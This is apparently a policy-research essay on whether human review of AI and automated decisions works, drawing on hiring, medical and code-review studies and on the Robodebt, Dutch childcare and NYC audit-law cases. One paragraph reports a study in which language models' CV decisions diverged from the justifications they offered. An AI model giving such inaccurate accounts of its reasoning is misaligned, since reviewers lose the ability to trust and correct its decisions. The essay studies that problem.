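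The candidates were about equally qualified, so an employer who followed the recommendation didn't end up with a worse one, and using advice to break a tie isn't obviously unreasonable. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw only two lists from a biased system. This kind of bias is a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer who handles them one at a time may never have the information to detect it. An employer could comply with a rule requiring a person to look at every application and still reproduce the system's preferences.

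Medical advice can be checked against a correct answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70 percent of participants consulted the system. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

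All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specified that the training should cover how to evaluate a model's output. The training didn't remove the problem, and without an untrained comparison group, the trial couldn't show whether training reduced it.

Both groups had advice, so the gap may also combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the help of correct ones. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals separated these effects better. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, correct AI support greatly improved the participants' decisions, and incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were without any.

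Neither finding settles whether doctors should use the system. Suppose reviewers get 70 percent of cases right unaided, 90 percent with correct advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. If the system is wrong in a share p of cases, their accuracy with it is

90(1 − p) + 50p = 90 − 40p percent,

which beats 70 percent whenever p is below one half. These reviewers are bad at catching errors and still better off with the system. Experimenters choose how often the advice is wrong, so their trials measure how people respond to an error. A hospital would also need to know how often its own system makes one.

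### Whether unaided skill fades

Reviewers can only catch errors they are able to recognise, and the best evidence on whether AI erodes that ability comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without the software, before and after it was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

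The study compared three months before the software arrived with three months after, without randomisation, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. The review's search found no other direct evidence of loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

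| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use for other patients) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary. Those doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

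That explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 percent to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved simply by gaining experience over the two years.

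Learning with AI may even help trainees. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) linked AI-assisted training to better quality measures in trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

The two main studies correspond to different situations an office might face. Caseworkers whose drafting system fails for a morning are like the Polish doctors, who switched suddenly to unaided work during a period of regular use. An office that gives up its system for good is closer to the Norwegian trial, and its staff might recover any skill they had lost. None of these studies tested whether doctors notice the software's mistakes, and finding a polyp on a screen is very different from weighing a disability claim. The studies support keeping some unaided practice as a precaution,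 but they don't establish that reviewers become incompetent.

### When the queue grows

Experiments usually give participants a fixed number of cases, but in a workplace AI can also change how much there is to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues can review before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company roughly met it in the tenth month.

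Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an automated tool rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. This is close to what the quota arithmetic predicts.

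The extra volume reduced review of all code, and reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive human review. They also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared the human review rates of AI-assisted and other pull requests in public repositories for AI research and development, and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

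It is unclear whether the thinner review caused harm. At the company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few errors. But He and colleagues warn that these measures cover a short period and miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Reviewers who approved code without comment might also have read it carefully and found nothing to fix. The company was unusually keen on AI and had unlimited budgets for the tools, so its figures are weak evidence about the average employer.

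### Whom a review requirement protects

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they might make matters worse. In his view, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it in the wrong cases. But the promise of oversight reassures the public and officials, so agencies can adopt faulty or controversial systems that they couldn't otherwise justify, without fixing them.

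Nevada's appeals system, for example, depends on human referees to catch wrong rulings. On Green's view, the state should have to show that the referees do this before it can rely on their signatures.

Green proposed that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its planned form of oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. This would shift the burden of proof from people who doubt the oversight to the agency that relies on it.

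Niu borrows the idea of the moral crumple zone from Madeleine Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator who takes the blame for a failure protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that years of automated flying had given them little practice for such a situation.

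Together, these arguments suggest that an organisation can benefit from a weak reviewer, both because having one makes the system easier to approve and because the person who signed off gets the blame when it fails.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person in an automated process can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as respecting the dignity of the people affected or slowing the process down. A claimant might reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person were no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify an agency's decision to approve an error-prone system on the grounds that its staff would catch the errors.

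Under Green's alternative, the officials who review an agency's justification could approve it as readily as caseworkers approve drafts, and for similar reasons. But they would have far fewer documents to read and could spend more time on each.

Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but she chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how often. Not every blamed operator is a crumple zone. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* had the training to look up the citations, could have done so and was free not to file the brief, so it seems fair that the court held him responsible. A caseworker who has six minutes and a summary without page references has less chance of catching errors. The conditions for meaningful review can also help to divide blame between her and her managers. She should answer for the errors she could have caught, and the managers who set her quota and chose her tools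 should answer for the rest.

### When review works

Review is more likely to work when the reviewer can check the output against something the system didn't write. A model's own reasons are a poor substitute. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs and found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they offered. A recruiter who reads only the justification could approve a decision that was made on other grounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Page references to the original file would give a reviewer more to check than a paragraph of reasoning. Finding bias also requires someone to look at many decisions together.

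Checking must also be easy enough that people do it. The same review article reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. Organisations can require fewer reviews and allow more time for each. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, and setting targets for the depth of review alongside targets for output. The Claude Code figures support this approach, because users pushed back on plans far more often than on single actions. An office might let renewals with no change of circumstances pass automatically and give caseworkers half an hour for each refusal, but it would have to admit that nobody reviews the renewals.

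Knowledge of the subject probably helps more than general warnings about AI. In a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more radiological training was associated with much lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09). The sample was very small, and the participants read written cases, not images. Specific preparation can also shift decisions. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations before screening the CVs increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the job's stereotype by 13 percent.

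Researchers have studied reviewers' power to decide otherwise less than the other conditions. In the hiring and medical experiments, participants could ignore the system without harming their careers, and many still followed it, so freedom to disagree is not enough. No one has measured how many more errors get through when a manager counts overrides, or when rejecting a draft puts a caseworker behind on her quota. An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting known errors among their ordinary cases, under their ordinary quotas, and counting how many they reject.

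## What rules on model safety and bias cover and what they leave out

Few laws require an organisation to test its reviewers in this way. Laws more often require a test of the AI system, and the system's score doesn't depend on how fast the staff using it have to work.

A model-level rule requires tests of an AI model or tool, or sets limits on it. It might require a developer to check whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, or an employer to check whether a hiring tool scores women lower than men. A use-level rule governs how an organisation uses a system, including who must review its output. An inspector can check compliance with a model-level rule by examining the system's output, but for a use-level rule she would have to examine the organisation, including its quotas, its records and what its reviewers see.

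The argument that model-level rules can miss reliance is short:

1. A model-level test measures a system's outputs under test conditions.
2. Reliance is a property of the organisation that uses the system. It depends on how often staff follow the outputs and on whether they could do the work without them.
3. A system can therefore pass every model-level test while nobody examines the organisation's reliance on it.

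The tests could still be worth having, and the organisation's reliance could prove justified if anyone examined it.

### One hiring tool at two firms

Auditors often measure bias in hiring with the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. By custom, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination.

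Imagine a tool that recommends 330 of 1,000 men for interview and 300 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.33 ≈ 0.91,

which is comfortably above 0.8. Two firms buy the tool. At the first, recruiters follow its recommendations in a random half of cases and read the CVs themselves in the other half. At the second, they follow it every time. The tool's ratio is 0.91 at both firms, because the calculation includes nothing that the recruiters did. If the tool failed tomorrow, the first firm could probably carry on, but the second might have nobody who had read a CV in months.

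An audit of the firms' final choices would pick up some of the difference. If recruiters who read the CVs choose 31 percent of men and 31 percent of women, the first firm selects 32 percent of men and 30.5 percent of women, a ratio of 0.95. The second firm's ratio stays at 0.91. But an auditor couldn't tell from the 0.95 that recruiters had followed the tool half the time, because a slightly fairer tool that they always followed would produce the same ratio.

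### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed one of the first laws to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates can ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

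The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how much the employer relies on the tool, but the law's main requirement is a test of the tool itself. A covered employer has to publish impact ratios but does not have to show how its recruiters use the scores.

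The rules require an audit even when a tool only screens CVs and people make the final choice. But an employer can easily stay outside the definition. If a firm ranks candidates on the tool's rating, their qualifications and their experience, each worth a third, no criterion outweighs the others, so the law doesn't seem to apply. Yet when all the candidates have similar qualifications and experience, the rating alone determines their order.

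The definition also covers only predictions and classifications, such as scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. It would probably exclude a system that condensed each application to a page, as the benefits office's summariser does with claims.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the audits that employers had published. By early November 2024, about 16 months after the law took effect, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant tracking software, according to an industry report.

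The missing audits are hard to interpret. An employer without one may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may not use such a tool at all. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, calls this situation "null compliance". To tell these employers apart, outsiders would need to see how recruiters use the tool's output, and the law doesn't give them that access.

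The published audits also show little about how each employer uses its tool. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so a firm's audit can contain very little of its own data, or none if the firm is new to the tool. When there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit based on scores from a random-number function and another whose test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

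Missing data made the results harder to interpret. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Even so, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question, though they acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 percent.

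For tools that score candidates, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. If 51 of 100 men and 49 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. The same tool can therefore look fair in the audit and produce very unequal interview lists, depending on the employer's cut-off.

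A bad audit result has no automatic consequence under Local Law 144. The city's guidance includes a hypothetical audit of a "culture fit" score in which Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer with that result would comply just by publishing it. According to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city has confirmed that employers need not act on an audit's outcome.

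In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The fines are small for a large employer, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

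The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate, which could reveal something about how employers use the tools. Better enforcement of the audit requirement alone would produce more impact ratios, and more reliable ones, but would not show how often recruiters depart from the scores. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

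Employers still have to obey discrimination law when they use AI. Federal statutes apply to employment decisions "whether they are made by a human or an automated system", according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Illinois has also prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, while the federal government was retreating from such claims.

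These laws depend on what happened to the applicants, so applying them doesn't require deciding how far a tool replaced human discretion. They can hold an employer liable for relying on a biased tool, but they don't limit how heavily it relies on an unbiased one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed hundreds of thousands of people without using machine learning. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's regulator of banks and insurers.

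A person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave her income over a longer period, usually a year. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as her actual earnings in each one. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Many people on benefits, especially students, don't have stable earnings.

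For example, a student works full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, then studies for 13 fortnights, earning nothing and receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She earned A$26,000 over the year, which the formula averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights when she was studying. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$400 in each of those 13 fortnights. The formula therefore produces a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

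A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

In August 2022 the Australian government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with strong powers to gather evidence. Its *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported.

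Most rules for AI would not have applied to this formula. New York City's definition requires that a computer at least partly choose the inputs or their weights, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. Yet an ordinary accuracy test of the formula's output would easily have exposed the fault. The department could have taken old cases in which staff had seen payslips and compared the real fortnightly earnings with the averages. The case therefore supports only a narrow criticism of model-level rules, which is that a legal requirement to test learned models would not have covered this formula.

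A purchasing condition that applied only to systems bought from outside wouldn't have caught the formula either. The commission recommended a similar requirement for government proposals, however they are carried out. Each proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on this. For debt recovery measures, departments should also document the assumptions behind their costings.

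A decision log could have recorded whether each debt was based on payslips or only on an average, and whether an official had looked at it. Counting these entries would have shown how much the scheme depended on averaging. An auditor with access to the formula and a few hundred files could have found the incorrect debts. The commission recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions for independent experts to examine, and consider giving a public body the power to audit such decisions.

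But officials already had much of this information. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that this kind of averaging did not comply with the legislation. An outside law firm reached a similar view in 2018, in a draft that the department left unfinished. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the first-tier tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases and that several oversight agencies held inquiries while the scheme continued. JURIST reported that the commission also criticised Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, for failing to investigate the use of averaging properly when he was social services minister.

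The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Senior officials would have learned little from a log or an audit that their own lawyers hadn't already told them. Either might still have helped people outside the department, such as a claimant's lawyer who needed to show that her client's case was one of thousands. Some of the commission's recommendations aim to make officials respond to what they know. For example, it recommended that the Department of Social Services bring all significant tribunal decisions to its head's attention, and that it finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why it hasn't.

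### The Dutch childcare benefits case

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learned risk-scoring model to pick out childcare allowance applications for closer checks. Parents receive this allowance in advance, and the tax authority can later reclaim it. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and concluded that this was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

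A bias test could have caught the use of nationality, provided it compared how often each group was flagged. If the system flagged 2 percent of Dutch applicants and 5 percent of others, the others would be two and a half times as likely to face an investigation. But an auditor who treated avoiding a flag as the favourable outcome, as hiring audits treat being selected, would get an impact ratio of 95/98, or 0.97. When the bad outcome is rare, the ratio can be close to 1 even if one group suffers that outcome far more often. Reading the system's list of inputs would have been a simpler way to discover that it used nationality.

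Removing nationality from the model would not have changed the recovery rules. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't document the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. Even if an unbiased model or a lottery had chosen which parents to check, those who failed the check would still have faced financial ruin.

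The parliamentary committee that investigated the case published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, the parliament that had passed such a rigid law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the authority's interpretation of it. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing interpretation only in October 2019. When the report came out, the government estimated that about 26,000 parents had been affected, and it promised each victim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

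A condition at purchase or adoption could have required the tax authority to list and justify each of the model's inputs. A log could have shown what the reviewing officials saw. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that an official had to check the applications with the highest risk scores but received no information about why the model had scored them so highly. Without that information, officials could not meaningfully review the scores, whatever their skill or workload. An audit comparing the sums reclaimed with the sums in dispute would have exposed the recovery rules, even though they had nothing to do with the model.

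Here too, people inside the government knew of problems. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the same group. The harsh recoveries nevertheless continued. The recovery rules were a deliberate policy that courts had approved, so an audit would have needed authority to question the policy as well as the software.

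Ministers and senior officials chose the averaging formula and the strict recoveries, and kept them after warnings. So neither case is a clear example of staff gradually losing control to a system without noticing. The two cases are better evidence about the limits of model-level rules than about hidden reliance.

### When a score counts as the decision

EU law already regulates how organisations use automated systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point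 of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR can apply whether or not a system has learned from data. A formula that divides someone's income by 26 is automated processing, just as a neural network is. If the GDPR had applied in Australia, Article 22 could have covered a debt notice that no official had considered.

A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions seems to let an organisation escape it by adding a person who approves everything. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2018 that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines from the same year. Under the guidelines, a decision counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change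 the decision.

The EU court's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores (case C-634/21, December 2023) deals with a different problem, the gap in people's protection when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The court held that a score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court was concerned that the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and that the agency could refuse to explain a decision it claimed not to have made.

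The ruling comes close to a legal test of effective control, and it shows that legal scrutiny is not always limited to models. The same score from the same model could count as a decision at one bank and only as evidence at another, depending on how each bank uses it.

The ruling leaves the threshold for "strongly" open. Of the two firms with the same hiring tool, the one that always follows the recommendations would probably meet the test, but it is unclear whether following them half the time is enough. Someone would also have to prove how often recruiters depart from the recommendations, and any records of this belong to the firm. The case was about a numerical score, so it is uncertain whether its reasoning would apply to a summary that leaves out page 41 of a disability claim.

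A person affected by an automated decision can ask for a human to intervene, but this helps only if the reviewer can notice what went wrong. A reviewer who has six minutes and sees only the system's summary is depending on the system under review, and may simply repeat its decision.

Article 22 also protects individuals from particular decisions. It isn't meant to establish whether a bank could still assess loans if its scoring system failed, and it doesn't apply to systems that check invoices or write software.

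### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act comes closer to regulating the organisation. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, asylum and public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

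Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs.

These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs. Article 14 should help her get the information, and Article 26 the skill and the power to decide differently from the AI. Neither article expressly mentions time. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with 80 drafts a day lacks the "support" Article 26 requires, but the office could answer that she has a trained supervisor and a help desk. Until a court or regulator settles the point, it is uncertain whether Article 26 limits quotas.

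The duties also cover whether people are in a position to oversee the system, but not whether they catch its errors. An office could train all its caseworkers, give them written authority to override any draft and remind them daily about automation bias, and they might still miss most of the wrong drafts. In the medical trial with flawed ChatGPT suggestions, a 20-hour course on AI did not prevent the harm. Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to test reviewers with planted errors or report how many they find.

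Article 6 exempts a system in a sensitive area from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system that performs only a preparatory task can qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

A provider might describe the benefits office's search tool or its summariser as preparatory. That may well be right for the search tool, but the summariser is harder to classify because it prepares the file for the caseworker and can also change the outcome whenever she doesn't open the original. The provider makes the initial assessment, usually before anyone knows how the caseworkers will use the system. As with New York City's law, coverage depends partly on how much people rely on the system, and the party that classifies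 it may know little about that reliance and have an interest in finding that the duties don't apply.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system presents certain serious risks, such as to health or fundamental rights. This is workable only if the deployer can manage without the system. If the benefits office hasn't kept a fallback, it can obey the law only by leaving claimants without decisions. Its managers would then have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk wasn't serious enough to require suspension, so it seems wise to examine reliance before they face that choice.

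None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. There is therefore no enforcement record to show how regulators will interpret "support" or "materially influencing". An office that introduces AI-drafted decisions now could rely on them for more than a year before the duties apply, and some of the staff who remember the old way of working may have left by then.

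### What better models contribute

Better models can prevent more harm than better review, particularly when reviewers have little time. In the invented benefits office, where one draft in ten was wrong and the caseworker fully checked a quarter of them, six wrong decisions went out each day. If a better model is wrong once in a hundred drafts, the same checking would let through an average of 0.6 a day. To match that with the old model, she would have to fully check 74 of the 80 drafts and skim the rest, which would take almost 19 hours a day.

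Testing a model for bias can also reveal patterns that a recruiter who sees only a few lists of candidates would miss. One test can protect applicants at every firm that uses the tool.

Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on its past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, because the staff who made those decisions apparently had too. Comparing selection rates between groups could have exposed both the program's bias and the staff's. Requiring a person to approve each choice might have achieved very little, since that person could easily have shared the staff's prejudice.

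As models improve, organisations can come to rely on them more, and with better reason. When one draft in a hundred is wrong, a caseworker who fully checks 20 a day finds an error about once a week. Her manager could reasonably ask whether those checks are worth five hours of her day, and might raise her quota again. That could be right for claimants as long as the model stays that accurate. If the model then became less accurate, the office might not find out for months, because it would have stopped doing the checks that reveal errors.

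## Procurement rules and what a buyer can require

An office that no longer checks its drafting system may not notice when the model gets worse, but its contract can require the provider to announce changes. The contract can also give the office the right to test new versions, stop using the system and take its data elsewhere. A procurement rule requires the buyer to include terms like these.

Regulation applies to everyone who carries out an activity. For example, the provider of a high-risk system will have duties under the AI Act whether or not a customer asks for them. A procurement rule binds the buyer and affects the provider only through the contract, so a provider that dislikes the terms can decline the sale.

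An internal policy binds only the organisation's own staff, and its managers can often waive it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that much of the federal government buys from, has an internal policy for AI. It requires GSA staff to get approval from the chief information officer's department before they use AI (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The policy places no duties on AI providers.

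A disability claimant isn't a party to the office's contract with the provider, so she usually can't enforce a term herself if the provider breaks it and the office doesn't object.

### From the decision to buy to the exit

Before the invented benefits office compares drafting systems, it has to decide whether to buy one at all. It needs to know how long a claim takes, how often caseworkers get one wrong, and what else might help, such as two more caseworkers or a better search tool. The time and error figures are fairly easy to collect before the purchase and very hard to reconstruct once everyone works from the system's drafts.

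The specification then sets the system's role in the decision. For example, the office could let the system draft approvals but require the caseworker to reach a provisional decision from the file before she sees a draft refusal. Such a limit on use probably affects reliance more directly than any other term in the purchase.

It is also an odd term to put in a contract with the provider, because the office is the party that has to obey it, and few providers would object to a customer relying too heavily on their product. The office would do better to make both the limit and the daily quota assumed in the business case conditions of its own approval to buy. If the promised saving depends on 80 cases a day, the official who approves the purchase should know that a caseworker could fully check only a quarter of them.

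The office should next test the system on its own cases. Suppose experienced staff decide 200 old claims afresh, and the office compares their decisions with the system's drafts. At 24 minutes a claim, the staff would need 80 hours. If the system is wrong in 10 percent of all cases, a random sample of 200 will usually contain between 12 and 28 wrong drafts. The test could therefore distinguish an error rate of 10 percent from 20 percent, but not from 12 percent. A rare illness might come up only twice, which is too few cases to judge how well the system handles it.

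Three contract terms matter while the system is in use. Notice of model changes lets the office repeat its test before a new version goes live. Access to logs lets it see what the system produced. The right to suspend lets it stop using the system without breaching the contract, although an office without a fallback will hesitate to do so.

At renewal, the office's reliance affects the price. Imagine that ten caseworkers decide 800 claims a day from drafts. Working by hand at 20 claims each, the office would need 40 caseworkers, and at $70,000 a year the extra 30 would cost $2.1 million. If a rival sells an equivalent system, the office also has the option of switching. The most it would rationally pay to stay for another year is

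min(M, R + S),

where M is the extra cost of working by hand, R is the rival's price and S is the cost of moving. With R at $300,000 and S at $200,000, the limit is $500,000. With no rival it is $2.1 million, even if the first year's licence was free. The calculation also assumes that the office could find 30 people who know how to decide a claim.

Data portability, the right to take records away in a form that other systems can read, lowers S. A fallback keeps M affordable. The office needs to negotiate portability before it signs, because it will have much less bargaining power once it wants to leave.

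### The GSA's clause and its three versions

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 shows which of these terms a very large buyer can obtain. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft circulated in March 2026, required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. The draft did not explain what counted as an AI capability, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). It would also have overridden sellers' own terms, even those the government had already accepted, and stopped contractors from refusing to produce an output because of a discretionary company policy.

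GSA first gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to 3 April. In June it published a narrower version in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, which works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

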